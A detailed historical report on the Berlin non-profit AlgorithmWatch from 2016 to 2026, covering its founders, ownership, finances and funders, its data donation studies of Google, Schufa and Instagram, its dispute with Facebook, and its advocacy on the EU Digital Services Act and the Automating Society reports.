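# AlgorithmWatch from 2016 to 2026: its history, leadership and changing work

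## Founding, leadership, staff and money, 2016 to 2026

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit in Berlin, with a sister organization in Zurich. It investigates how companies and public authorities use software to make decisions about people, and campaigns for rules on that use. Four people launched it in May 2016 without funding. By 2025 the Berlin organization received about €2 million a year, almost all from foundations and one federal ministry.

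AlgorithmWatch focuses on automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make, prepare or steer decisions about people. In the organization's early texts, ADM stood for "algorithmic decision making". Its *Mission Statement* limits this focus to socially relevant processes, meaning those that predict or prescribe human action or make decisions automatically.

Credit scoring shows why the definition also covers software that only prepares a decision. A credit bureau runs data about a person through a procedure that produces a score. A bank checks the score before it grants a home loan, and a phone company does so before it signs a contract. An employee may still take the final decision, but the score weighs heavily in it. Matthias Spielkamp, one of the four founders, used this example in an interview with Frank Odenthal, *Can an algorithm help us to make decisions?* (2018), for the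 online magazine FairPlanet, citing the German credit bureau Schufa. A woman had gone to the Federal Court to find out how Schufa had assessed her, and the court had ruled that she had no right to know. Data protection officers could inspect Schufa's procedures, but AlgorithmWatch thought they lacked the expertise to do it properly.

In the same interview, Spielkamp called AlgorithmWatch an advocacy organization that wants to argue from facts and has to gather some of them itself. He did not object to the technology as such, but wanted its use to be legitimate and open to democratic control. He regarded transparency as only a precondition for that.

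### The founding

Spielkamp, a journalist, had co-founded the online magazine iRights.info. For four years he tried to raise money for workshops on journalists' role in holding the users of algorithms to account. He told Odenthal that every donor he approached was sceptical and did not know what he was talking about. He, the data journalist and software entrepreneur Lorenz Matzat and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig then applied to the Volkswagen Foundation, a large German research funder. The foundation turned down their proposal, which included a project on predictive policing, software that forecasts crime.

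Some time later Matzat emailed Spielkamp that he had reserved the Twitter name and the web domain "Algorithmwatch". Spielkamp remembered that email as the moment the group knew what to do. They would stop asking for money first and instead publish a manifesto and a mission statement, show that the public needed to know more about these systems, and hope that funders would follow. The fourth founder was Lorena Jaume-Palasí, who also sat on a Spanish government expert panel on AI and big data.

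Their model came partly from the United States. According to Axel Bruns's *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (2025), Spielkamp credited Nick Diakopoulos's Tow Center study, *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, in a keynote in Hamburg in September 2025. The study called for more work on how algorithms exercise power over society. Such work needs the speed and style of investigative journalism, but newsrooms were finding it harder to pay for. Spielkamp saw room for an organization that would use the tools of data journalism and rely from the start on money from philanthropic foundations.

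AlgorithmWatch (2016) announced its launch on 4 May 2016 in a short notice in German and English. The founders presented their manifesto at that year's re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. In Bruns's summary, they argued that automated decision-making (ADM) systems are black boxes that somebody has to open before anyone can be held accountable for what the systems do. The mission statement set four tasks: to watch such systems, explain them to the public, connect experts from different disciplines, and help develop remedies that combine technology, regulation and suitable oversight bodies.

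The founders worked unpaid at first. Spielkamp told Odenthal that the first funding arrived a year after the launch, which puts it in 2017. That year the initiative also ran its first data donation project, with support from several German state media authorities, and became a company, AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH. A gGmbH is a German limited company with charitable status, whose shareholders may not take its profits.

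This sequence explains why accounts differ on the founding year. Odenthal dated the founding to the end of 2015, presumably because the four had agreed on the project by then. Spielkamp's keynote of September 2025, which looked back on ten years of work, also fits a 2015 founding. AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* gives 2017, the year the company was formed, and Spielkamp also counted from 2017 when he spoke in March 2024 of "the first seven years". The best date for the start of the organization's public work is 2016, when it launched publicly.

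### Leadership and ownership

An early "about" page by AlgorithmWatch names all four founders but says Matzat and Spielkamp ran the company, with Spielkamp as executive director. The page is undated but probably comes from around October 2018, when FairPlanet printed an almost word-for-word identical biography of Spielkamp. A comment linked to the page lists Jaume-Palasí as executive director, who may have held the title earlier or alongside Spielkamp.

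It is unclear when and why Jaume-Palasí and Zweig left. The wording of the "about" page suggests that neither was helping to run the company by about 2018. AlgorithmWatch did not mention either of them when it announced a change of shareholders in 2024, though it thanked Matzat at some length.

Matzat headed research and development until the beginning of 2022, according to AlgorithmWatch's staff profile *Lorenz Matzat*, and then remained a shareholder. On 25 May 2022 AlgorithmWatch announced on its *Blog* that Christina Elmer was joining as a shareholder. Elmer is professor of digital journalism and data journalism at TU Dortmund University and had worked for years at the magazine *Der Spiegel*, whose website was an early media partner of AlgorithmWatch. In February 2024 Angela Müller, the head of the Swiss organization, became a shareholder and Matzat left. According to AlgorithmWatch (2024),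 he wanted to concentrate on JETZT STUDIOS, a company he had founded in 2023 with the Swiss journalist Rosanna Grüter to help newsrooms and non-profits cope with generative AI. Spielkamp said at the time that Müller's share would bring Berlin and Zurich closer together.

The ownership has not changed since. The notes to AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026) list Spielkamp with 50% of the shares and Elmer and Müller with 25% each, but these percentages are rounded. Spielkamp holds €12,503 of the €25,005 capital, one euro more than the other two together. Votes in a German limited company follow capital unless the articles provide otherwise, and under that default he could win a simple majority vote on his own. AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders* page still listed the same three people in October 2026. It describes Müller as an executive board member in Berlin, responsible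 for strategy, but Spielkamp is legally the sole managing director and represents the company alone.

Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung's *Bericht über die freiwillige Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31.12.2025* (2026), the full German audit report, shows how much control the other bodies have over the managing director. The supervisory board monitors the management and has an unrestricted right to information and to see the company's papers. It examines the annual accounts and the budget and makes a recommendation on each to the shareholders. The shareholders appoint and dismiss the managing director and the supervisory board members, and they must approve any business outside the ordinary run. The three board members are unpaid. On 3 November 2025 Katharina de la Durantaye, a law professor in Berlin, took over the chair from Steffen Wenzel, who stayed on the board. The third member is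 Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a lawyer and former federal minister.

This arrangement has a weak point, because the supervisory board supervises a director who owns half of the company that appoints the board. Small founder-led companies often have this structure, and the accounts show no sign of a conflict, but the board's independence depends more on its members' standing than on its legal powers.

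### Staff and accounts

The Berlin organization grew quickly in 2025. The table shows its accounts for 2023 to 2025, in thousands of euros, and its staff count. The 2023 and 2024 accounts are from AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2024* (2025), and the staff count is from the transparency page.

| Year | Staff | Income | Of which grants | Staff costs | Result for the year | Unspent grants at year end |
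|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 1,805 | 1,757 | 1,023 | +243 | 987 |
| 2024 | 21.5 (average over the year) | 2,054 | 1,805 | 1,047 | +341 | 737 |
| 2025 | 27 (average over the year) | 2,011 | 1,928 | 1,366 | −10 | 384 |
| 2026 | 26 (employees and interns in June) | – | – | – | – | – |

The headcounts for 2024 and 2025 are averages of employees over twelve months, while the 2026 figure is a count at one point in the year and includes interns, so they can't be used to tell whether the staff shrank between 2025 and 2026. None of the figures is a full-time equivalent, and many of the staff may work part-time.

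Staff costs rose by 30% in 2025 while the average number of employees rose by 26%, so most of the increase went to additional employees. The growth followed a reorganization in 2024, when AlgorithmWatch set up a communications and campaigns team and a Tech Research team alongside its journalism and policy staff. In spring 2025 it also moved from a sublet in Linienstraße to its own offices in Boyenstraße, and its annual rent rose from €51,000 to €80,000. Spending on printing, translation and outside services climbed from €90,000 to €200,000, but this is probably only a bookkeeping change, because a separate item of €110,000 for project fees disappeared in the same year.

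Grants made up 97% of income in 2023, 88% in 2024 and 96% in 2025. Donations came to €92,000 in 2024 and €35,000, or just under 2% of income, in 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) notes that about €42,000 donated in 2023 was not spent until 2024, which implies that the 2024 figure includes that money. If so, new donations were roughly €42,000 in 2023, €50,000 in 2024 and €35,000 in 2025.

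The last column of the table shows grant money that AlgorithmWatch has received but not yet spent. Funders often pay in advance, and the accounts treat this money as a debt to the funder until AlgorithmWatch spends it on the agreed purpose. Only then does it count as income. The stock of unspent grants fell by €250,000 in 2024 and by another €354,000 in 2025, so part of the 2025 grant income was money that had arrived in earlier years. After a small correction for grants still owed to the organization, new payments were roughly €1.6 million in 2025, about the same as in 2024, while spending rose from €1.73 million to €2.04 million. Another fall of €354,000 in 2026 would use up nearly all the remaining unspent grants.

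This does not necessarily mean trouble, because a multi-year grant paid early and spent on schedule produces the same pattern, and the balance sheet does not include grants that funders have promised but not yet paid. Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung also noted that in 2025 the organization raised substantial sums for building and maintaining the organization, so salaries no longer depend only on the length of single projects. However, the German balance sheet shows that some €450,000 of the advance money held at the end of 2024 was meant for use more than a year later, while none of the money held at the end of 2025 was. The money set aside for later years now consists of the organization's own reserves. These grew from about €55,000 at the end of 2022 to €639,000 two years later, and stood at €629,000 at the end of 2025, enough for three to four months of spending at that year's level.

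### Funders and independence

Spielkamp told Odenthal that AlgorithmWatch's money in 2018 came mainly from project grants by the Bertelsmann Foundation, the Hans Böckler Foundation and the Open Society Foundation, with some donations. The state media authorities also provided public money early on. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), the organization's entry in the official register of those who lobby the German parliament and government, gives the amounts of public funding for 2022. The federal research ministry paid between €170,001 and €180,000 for a data donation platform and a related research network. The environment ministry paid between €190,001 and €200,000 for SustAIn, a project on the sustainability of AI systems.

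Two years later, public funders had almost disappeared from the list. AlgorithmWatch reported no public grant above €10,000 for 2024 in Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Its largest funders that year were the Alfred Landecker Foundation, Stiftung Mercator, the Schöpflin Stiftung and the German Postcode Lottery, which together provided just over half of its income.

In 2025 a ministry became the largest funder of all. Four bodies each gave more than 10% of the budget, and Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) has the amounts, in bands of €10,000:

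- the Federal Ministry for Education, Family Affairs, Senior Citizens, Women and Youth, €420,001 to €430,000
- the Alfred Landecker Foundation, €270,001 to €280,000
- the Schöpflin Stiftung, €270,001 to €280,000
- Stiftung Mercator, €230,001 to €240,000

Together they supplied about 60% of income, and the ministry alone about 21%. The ministry funded AlgorithmWatch's part in a consortium called Zukunft D, under the federal programme *Demokratie leben!* ("Live democracy!"). The notes to the 2025 accounts list all grant income under foundations and other non-profit organizations and do not mention a ministry, possibly because the money came through a partner in the consortium. Without the ministry's money, grant income would have dropped from €1.8 million in 2024 to about €1.5 million.

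This raises a question about independence, because AlgorithmWatch also lobbies the federal government. It wants a national ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as live facial recognition, and opposes new biometric search powers for the police. It also calls for a public register of the AI systems that German authorities use. A government that pays a fifth of the budget could show its displeasure by not renewing a grant, without ever asking AlgorithmWatch to change its position. There is some evidence against such influence. In October 2025, the year of the grant, AlgorithmWatch sent the digital ministry position papers on the register and on the law implementing the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems. The digital ministry leads on that law, and the grant came from a different ministry. Lobbying in the legal sense is also a small part of the work, accounting for half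 a full-time post and between €30,001 and €40,000 in 2025. Staff may still choose their targets with funders in mind, and the same concern applies to the large foundations.

The organization's main safeguard is disclosure. As a member of a transparency initiative run by Transparency International Germany, it publishes its articles of association, its accounts, its decision-makers and every funder that provides more than 10% of its budget. No private individual gave that much in 2025. It also has its accounts audited voluntarily. The auditor, Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung, raised no objections for 2025 but did not examine whether each project grant was used for its proper purpose. Disclosure lets outsiders see the organization's dependence on a funder but does not reduce it. The disclosures are also inconsistent. AlgorithmWatch states on its transparency page that it belongs to no other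 organization, but its entry in the Lobbyregister lists four memberships. Three are networks or alliances, which it may not count, but the fourth is the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a registered association that litigates for civil rights.

AlgorithmWatch also depends on the state for its charitable status. In March 2026 the tax office confirmed its tax exemption until the end of 2029. Its articles list research, development cooperation, education and consumer protection as its purposes, but not political campaigning as such. One of its four memberships is in an alliance that seeks legal certainty for charities taking part in political debate, which suggests that AlgorithmWatch does not consider their legal position settled.

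Spielkamp has said that AlgorithmWatch needs a broader funding base. In the Hamburg keynote, as Bruns reported it, he described growing pressure on the funding of groups like his, alongside American attacks on EU platform law as "censorship", language that German and other European politicians had also taken up. AlgorithmWatch has been recruiting supporting members, the "Friends of AlgorithmWatch", from €5 a month, and describes regular donations as a way to "financial independence". Replacing the ministry's 2025 contribution would take more than 7,000 members paying €5 a month. For comparison, its newsletter on automation had 8,300 subscribers at the end of 2024.

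## Data from volunteers, the dispute with Facebook and the Digital Services Act, 2017 to 2023

The founders wanted to find out how opaque algorithms worked, but the companies that ran them kept their code and most of their data secret. AlgorithmWatch's first way around this was data donation, a research method in which volunteers hand over data from their own accounts, browsers or files. If enough users share the results an algorithm shows them, researchers can compare those results and work out something about the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch tried this on Google's search engine in 2017, on the credit bureau Schufa in 2018 and on Instagram from 2020.

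### Google searches before the 2017 election

The 2017 project tested the theory of the "filter bubble", which the internet activist Eli Pariser had put forward in 2011. He feared that personalized services would show people mostly what matched their existing views, until different groups no longer shared the same facts. Six of Germany's state media authorities commissioned a study of whether Google did this before the federal election of 24 September 2017. AlgorithmWatch worked on it with Katharina Zweig, one of its founders, and the research group she led at the technical university in Kaiserslautern. Spiegel Online, the website of *Der Spiegel*, joined as media partner and asked its readers to take part.

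*What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) describes the procedure. Each volunteer installed a plugin in Chrome or Firefox. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plugin searched Google and Google News for the same 16 terms, which were the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians. It sent the first page of results to a central server, along with the volunteer's approximate location, the browser language and whether the volunteer was logged in to Google. Since everyone searched for the same words at the same time, differences between the lists had to come from the way Google treated different users, for example because of their location, settings or past behavior.

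Volunteers installed the plugin 4,384 times, but the first Firefox version gave all its users the same identification number. The researchers therefore discarded about a third of the donated Google links and 41% of those from Google News. After further cleaning, they had 1,705 users for the ordinary search and 1,550 for the news search. About 500 people took part on a typical weekday.

These figures fit the 1,500 participants and 8 million datasets that Bruns noted from Spielkamp's keynote in 2025. However, each "dataset" is a single link on a results page. The researchers compared about 583,000 lists of results, which is still a large number for a study of this kind.

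The lists were very similar. A search for a politician returned about nine ordinary results, and any two volunteers shared seven to eight of them on average. On Google News they shared 17 to 18 out of 20. Searches for parties varied more, with two to four results differing, but location explained much of this. Two people's results for the Greens differed by three links on average, and by only one after the researchers removed the websites of local branches. For the Christian Social Union (CSU), the Bavarian conservative party, removing local sites made little difference, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

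A few volunteers received very different lists. Some got French pages about other organizations when the plugin searched for "AfD", a far-right German party, or pages about Colorado State University when it searched for "CSU". The researchers could reproduce this by changing the language setting of a Google account. In the cases they inspected, they found no sign that Google was showing people different political views, and they concluded that it was not creating isolated filter bubbles.

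Krafft, Gamer and colleagues had already published the team's main finding before the election. *Filterblase geplatzt?* ("Has the filter bubble burst?") reported that personalization by search engines seemed to matter less than people had widely assumed. The final report was more careful about generalizing. The volunteers had chosen to take part, so they did not represent Google's users in Germany, and the results applied only to these search terms and weeks. The researchers nevertheless expected a representative sample to show much the same degree of personalization.

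The choice of search terms is probably a bigger problem than the sample. A search for the name of a party or politician mostly returns official websites, social media accounts, Wikipedia and large news sites, so there is little to personalize. People who want to form an opinion may instead search for "rent control" or "refugees", which the project did not test. Spielkamp conceded in 2025 that the terms were generic and the participants not very diverse, and said a permanent, representative panel would have been desirable.

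*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (Matter, Hodler and Ladwig, 2022) suggests that the result depends on how a study is designed. The researchers created artificial users with different political leanings and let each build up a browsing history. The users' search results differed substantially, because Google favored local news and websites that a user had visited before. But Google did not generally favor websites that shared the user's ideology, which is consistent with the earlier study on the point that matters most for the filter bubble.

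### OpenSCHUFA

AlgorithmWatch next examined a system with more direct consequences for individuals, the credit scores of Schufa, which held data on about 67 million people in Germany. In early 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, launched OpenSCHUFA to reconstruct the secret formula behind the scores. They set a minimum goal of €30,000 on the crowdfunding site Startnext (2018), and more than 1,800 people gave nearly €44,000, which paid for the software.

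Donating data took far more effort than it had in the Google project. Volunteers had to ask Schufa for the free copy of their records they were legally entitled to and wait several weeks for it to arrive on paper. They then had to photograph or scan the main table and upload it for AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA*. They could also answer questions about their age, gender, income, postcode, recent moves and missed payments. Software turned the pictures into text that researchers could analyze.

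The Open Knowledge Foundation counted more than 30,000 requests to Schufa but only a little over 3,000 donated records. To protect the volunteers' privacy, the project had not collected email addresses, so it could not remind anyone to upload the letter when it came. Patrick Stotz, a data journalist at *Der Spiegel*, said in CJR's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019) that an optional reminder might have been better.

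After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, Schufa sent people less information than before and left out the scores from different versions of its formula, even though the regulation was supposed to strengthen people's right to their data. The project could not use records from after the change, and it had to give up its plan to recruit more donors from groups missing from the sample.

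Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analyzed the records and published their results on 28 November 2018. They worked separately from the two non-profits to protect their independence. Elmer, in *Algorithms in the Spotlight*, puts the sample at about 2,800 credit reports, while AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* gives a figure of roughly 2,000. The journalists found that:

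- some people had poor scores although Schufa held nothing negative about them, such as an unpaid debt
- for almost a quarter of the people in the sample, Schufa held at most three pieces of business information
- older people, women and people who had moved less often tended to score better, and young men worse
- the same person could get quite different scores from different versions of the formula, by up to 10% in one case, and some of Schufa's clients still used older versions

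The two non-profits and the journalists differed in how much they concluded from this. The Open Knowledge Foundation called the scoring procedure "broken", but said it could not tell how age, sex or moving house factored into the score. Elmer wrote that the results showed discrimination against certain groups, but stressed that the sample was not representative.

The sample could not prove systematic error because nobody knew how the donors differed from everyone else. Spielkamp told Odenthal that many came from AlgorithmWatch's own "bubble" and were well-off people without bad scores. *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), in the banking journal bank und markt, suggested the opposite, that people with mediocre scores had taken part because they felt unfairly treated. Either kind of skew could distort a comparison between young men and older women. The journal also criticised the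 sample for covering only 0.0042% of the people in Schufa's files. This is a weak objection, because a random sample of 2,800 people would have been large enough for many useful estimates.

The other reason is that a credit score predicts how likely someone is to pay, so a poor score for a person with no debts is not necessarily a mistake. To show that the predictions were wrong, researchers would have needed to know which people later failed to pay, which the donated records did not show. The journal argued that young men were rated worse because they got into unmanageable debt more often. A more accurate formula would not settle whether it is fair to judge an individual by such group statistics.

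The finding about different versions is much stronger because it comes from comparing scores for the same person, so it does not depend on whether the donors were typical. It was also new to people outside the company.

Politicians responded quickly but vaguely. The consumer protection minister, Katarina Barley, called on Schufa to be more transparent. The Open Knowledge Foundation credited the project with prompting a report on scoring by the government's advisory council on consumer affairs. That report came out a month before the journalists published their findings, so the findings can't have prompted it, though the campaign itself might have.

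Stronger rules came years later by other routes. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a score counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether someone gets a contract, which gives people the right to challenge it. Germany adopted new scoring rules, due to apply from November 2026, in a law implementing an EU directive on consumer credit. Schufa also switched to a new score in 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv), describes complaints from people who had lost points for moving house or for being young. The complaints resemble the 2018 findings and have a similar limit, since vzbv notes that they do not show how common such cases are.

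### Instagram and the dispute with Facebook

On 3 March 2020 AlgorithmWatch launched a project to find out how Instagram, owned by Facebook (now Meta), chose the posts in its users' feeds. The team compared the posts people saw with all the posts they could have seen. Comparing the feeds with each other would not have revealed much because feeds, unlike Google's search results, are different for every user by design.

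For the first investigation, 26 volunteers installed a browser add-on and followed a set of professional content creators. According to The Next Web's *Instagram’s algorithm prioritizes ‘scantily-clad’ photos, study finds* (2020), the add-on opened their Instagram homepage at regular intervals and recorded which posts appeared there. The team also collected everything the creators had posted. In *Undress or fail*, the project's data analysis, Schacht (2020) used ratings of how much skin each picture showed to compare the share of revealing pictures among all posts with their share among the posts that volunteers encountered. If Instagram's selection of posts did not depend on what a picture showed, or on anything connected with it, the two shares should have been about the same.

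Kayser-Bril reported in *Undress or fail* that pictures of women in underwear or bikinis and of bare-chested men made up 21% of the posts from the accounts studied, but 30% of the posts volunteers saw from those accounts. He concluded that Instagram was pushing creators to undress if they wanted to reach an audience.

The data do not show what caused the gap. Instagram may have favored posts that it expected to get many likes, without any rule about skin. The effect on creators would be much the same, but the preference would have come from users as well as the company. The sample was also very small. AlgorithmWatch's 2021 figure of about 1,500 volunteers counts the people who installed the add-on over 14 months, and the 2020 finding does not rest on them. AlgorithmWatch said it had not been able to carry out a precise audit, and claimed only that Instagram "likely" encouraged such pictures.

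The larger group of volunteers made other investigations possible. With three Dutch media organizations, AlgorithmWatch found that Instagram probably favored pictures of faces and ranked images containing text lower, which helped politicians but not posts about politics. The German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* used the donated data to show that posts from the far right appeared higher in users' feeds.

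Facebook rejected the research from the start. When AlgorithmWatch asked it for comment before publishing, the company replied on 28 May 2020 that the work was "flawed in a number of ways". On 2 March 2021 it said it had found problems with the methodology. It did not name the flaws either time, so outsiders could not judge whether they were serious.

In early May 2021 Facebook asked for a meeting and raised two new objections. It said the add-on broke its terms of service, which prohibit automated data collection. It also said the project violated the GDPR, because the volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had never agreed to take part. Facebook said it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter, which AlgorithmWatch understood as a threat to sue.

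AlgorithmWatch answered that volunteers were only sharing what Facebook had already shown them. It also pointed to its published source code, which had the server delete other people's data as soon as it arrived. This makes the privacy objection much weaker but does not remove it, because the data still left the volunteer's browser. No court decided the question. AlgorithmWatch felt it could not risk a lawsuit against a company worth a trillion dollars, and on 13 July 2021 it ended the project and deleted its data. Its media partners kept anonymized copies, so the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* could publish its results afterwards.

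AlgorithmWatch made the dispute public in August 2021, after Facebook blocked the accounts of researchers at New York University who were collecting political advertisements with a similar add-on. Facebook confirmed the May meeting to the technology site The Verge, but denied threatening to sue. It said it had wanted the project to comply with its terms and continue, and that research must not put people's privacy at risk. AlgorithmWatch and Facebook disagreed mainly about what "more formal engagement" meant. The effect on a small organization was probably similar whether or not Facebook intended to go to court.

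Bruns's notes on the 2025 keynote differ from the account AlgorithmWatch published in August 2021, which is more reliable because it appeared within weeks of the shutdown and gives dates. The 2021 account describes a project on Instagram that had already run for more than a year, and it mentions a meeting but no cease-and-desist letter. According to the notes, the project began in 2021, studied political posts on Facebook and ended after a cease-and-desist request.

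AlgorithmWatch continued to use data donation after it closed the Instagram project. Two days later, on 15 July 2021, it began collecting data through DataSkop, the donation platform that the federal research ministry helped to fund. Until 25 August, volunteers could donate data showing how their viewing history influenced YouTube's recommendations and search results during the German election campaign. An early finding was that *Die Welt*, a conservative newspaper owned by the publisher Axel Springer, dominated YouTube's news section. In January 2023 AlgorithmWatch reported on donations of TikTok data. But the Instagram case had shown that a platform could stop such a project by citing its own terms of service, which gave AlgorithmWatch a strong argument for a legal right to data.

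### Research access in the Digital Services Act

AlgorithmWatch had been asking for such a right before the dispute. Its Governing Platforms project looked for ways to make access to platform data legally binding. In June 2020 it published a study arguing, against Facebook, that companies could give researchers data without violating users' privacy. In September 2020 it proposed to the European Commission that independent institutions manage researchers' access to platform data. The Commission was then preparing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms.

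The Commission's proposal of December 2020 gave researchers access only if they were affiliated with academic institutions. This would have excluded AlgorithmWatch and most other groups that investigated platforms. AlgorithmWatch asked lawmakers to include civil society organizations and journalists.

The dispute with Facebook brought this demand much more attention. More than 6,000 people signed AlgorithmWatch's open letter against the suppression of public interest research. Later in 2021, AlgorithmWatch wrote to the members of the European Parliament's internal market committee, which was leading the work on the DSA. This letter, signed by 22 academics and independent researchers and 29 civil society organizations, called for access for "a broad base of vetted public interest researchers".

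The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022. Its Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and sets different rules for internal and public data.

To get internal data, such as records of how a platform ranks posts, researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks, meaning harms that a very large service may cause to society, or what the platform does about those risks. They must publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform, which can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

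Non-profits can qualify for this, but their position is less secure than a university's. The article refers only to research organizations. Under one of the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, these may include civil society organizations that do scientific research to support their public interest mission. AlgorithmWatch therefore has to convince a regulator that its work counts as scientific research.

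Platforms must also give researchers access to data that is publicly visible on their services, and the article explicitly includes researchers at non-profit organizations. For this data, researchers must meet the conditions on independence, funding, data protection and need, but they do not have to belong to a research organization or get a regulator's approval first.

AlgorithmWatch got much of what it wanted on non-profits, but journalists gained no right of their own. National regulators do the vetting, and the law allows for independent advisory bodies but does not create the institutions AlgorithmWatch had proposed. Article 40 also does not explicitly protect tools like the Instagram add-on. The rule on public data does not clearly cover a volunteer's personal feed either, because the feed is not public in the way a politician's page is.

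### How much influence AlgorithmWatch had

After the internal market committee voted on the DSA in December 2021, AlgorithmWatch wrote that the vote showed its work had "made an impact". Spielkamp said in 2025 that EU leaders had adopted many of the organisation's proposals.

The course of the legislation is consistent with this. In January 2022 the Parliament adopted a negotiating position that added vetted non-profit bodies to the academics in the Commission's proposal, which was the main change requested in the letter. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Parliament who had drafted the civil liberties committee's opinion on the DSA, had also asked the Commission about the Instagram case. AlgorithmWatch reported the answer on 11 January 2022.

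But many others were pressing for the same thing. The 29 organizations that signed the letter had their own contacts and campaigns, and AlgorithmWatch also listed a joint civil society briefing for the final negotiations. Facebook's decision to block the New York researchers gave lawmakers a second, better-known example of the problem. In November 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked thousands of internal documents, testified before the committee that was about to vote. With those documents, she made the case for outside scrutiny to a far larger audience than AlgorithmWatch could reach.

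It is therefore fair to say that AlgorithmWatch helped organize a successful coalition and gave it one of its best examples. There is much less evidence that the law would have looked different without AlgorithmWatch. The coalition also didn't get everything it wanted, because the final negotiations removed the Parliament's separate category for non-profits from the rule on internal data and left only the recital.

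## Surveys and reporting on automated systems, the Swiss branch and the AI Act, 2019 to 2026

Each data donation project examined one company's system, but nobody had an overview of the automated systems that European authorities and companies were using. From 2019 AlgorithmWatch published collections of cases, which it later used in its journalism and its campaign on the AI Act.

### The Automating Society reports

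European debates about automated decision-making (ADM) had relied mostly on American examples, such as software that estimates whether a prisoner will commit another crime. AlgorithmWatch published *Automating Society* in 2019 to supply European ones. The report covered Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, with a separate chapter on the EU. The Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Open Society Foundations, which already funded AlgorithmWatch, supported the report.

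The contributors included journalists, academics and lawyers who knew the language and politics of the country they wrote about. They all researched the same four questions: how people there discussed automated decision-making (ADM), what rules they had proposed, which bodies oversaw it, and which systems were already in use. They had only about five days for this, which left no time to file freedom of information requests or to press companies and authorities that refused to answer. When it was unclear whether a case counted as ADM, the report usually included it.

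The result was a list of more than 60 examples, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's press release *When Machines Decide* (29 January 2019). In Finland, a company offered to scan job applicants' private email accounts and produce personality profiles for employers. The company said that practically no applicant refused, but people who need a job have little freedom to refuse. The Dutch government used the SyRI system to detect welfare fraud. In France, a law already required public authorities to make their algorithms transparent, but according to the press release, none of them complied.

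AlgorithmWatch recommended that governments train civil servants, give oversight bodies more expertise and fund civil society groups. It also warned them not to rely on data protection law alone, using predictive policing as an example. Software that sends more patrols to a neighborhood may not use any personal data, in which case the GDPR does not apply. Anti-discrimination law may not help either, because the software does not single out any individual.

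The report also asked politicians to concentrate on current systems instead of superintelligence, which Spielkamp called "practically irrelevant" in the press release. AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss organization, made a similar argument in September 2025 in a position paper against focusing on artificial general intelligence. AI systems had advanced a great deal since 2019, so this position now needed a stronger defense.

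In April 2019 AlgorithmWatch published a similar survey of Germany, the *Atlas of Automation*, which Matzat edited. The Swiss organization later produced its own atlas, which records who uses automated systems in Switzerland and for what purpose.

The second European report, AlgorithmWatch and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), added Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland, and focused on the public sector. It combined research with journalistic stories and comics. It opened with the British exam scandal of August 2020. When the pandemic forced schools to cancel final exams, the exam regulator used software to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Thousands of students received lower grades than they expected. After protests, the government replaced the software's results with the grades teachers had predicted.

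The report also included an update on SyRI. Dutch civil rights activists had taken the government to court, and in February 2020 judges in The Hague stopped the system because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. VioGén, which the Spanish authorities had used since 2007 to assess risk in domestic violence cases, was one of the few systems the report described as useful.

This time AlgorithmWatch and the Bertelsmann Stiftung made more specific recommendations, including an EU law requiring public registers of the ADM systems that authorities use. They also called for national centers of expertise, reliable methods for auditing algorithms, and a ban on face recognition in public that might amount to mass surveillance.

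Such an inventory is good evidence that systems are in use, since one well-documented case proves that. It cannot show how common they are, because the number of cases depends on how long the contributors searched and what authorities were willing to disclose. The 2020 report stated that the use of ADM had "vastly increased in just over a year", and that face recognition, nearly absent from the first edition, had spread across Europe. Some of that growth was surely real, but comparing the two editions does not measure it, because the second covered more countries and had a different focus. In the talk *Automating Society 2020*, the project's manager, Chiusi (2020), described the picture as "still not exhaustive".

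The reports are also weak evidence of how much harm the systems do. The 2020 edition concluded that the vast majority of uses put people at risk rather than helping them, but said that judging their real impact would take more data. Scandals are easier to find than systems that work without problems. A fair judgment would also compare the systems' decisions with those people would make without the software. In the British case, the regulator had expected teachers' predictions to be too generous, so the alternative had errors too.

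### Journalism, fellowships and border surveillance

AlgorithmWatch's journalists could spend more time on a single case than the people who wrote the surveys. They published their work on the organization's website and in its newsletter on automation, often together with other media. In 2023 AlgorithmWatch also began the Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship for outside journalists and researchers. One six-month investigation led to *False Positives*, a podcast with the news agency Agence France-Presse about automated discrimination in finance and people who lose their bank accounts. The fifth call for applications closed on 15 September 2025. According to AlgorithmWatch's blog, the eight new fellows work on digital surveillance and on intimate images made with AI without the consent of the people shown.

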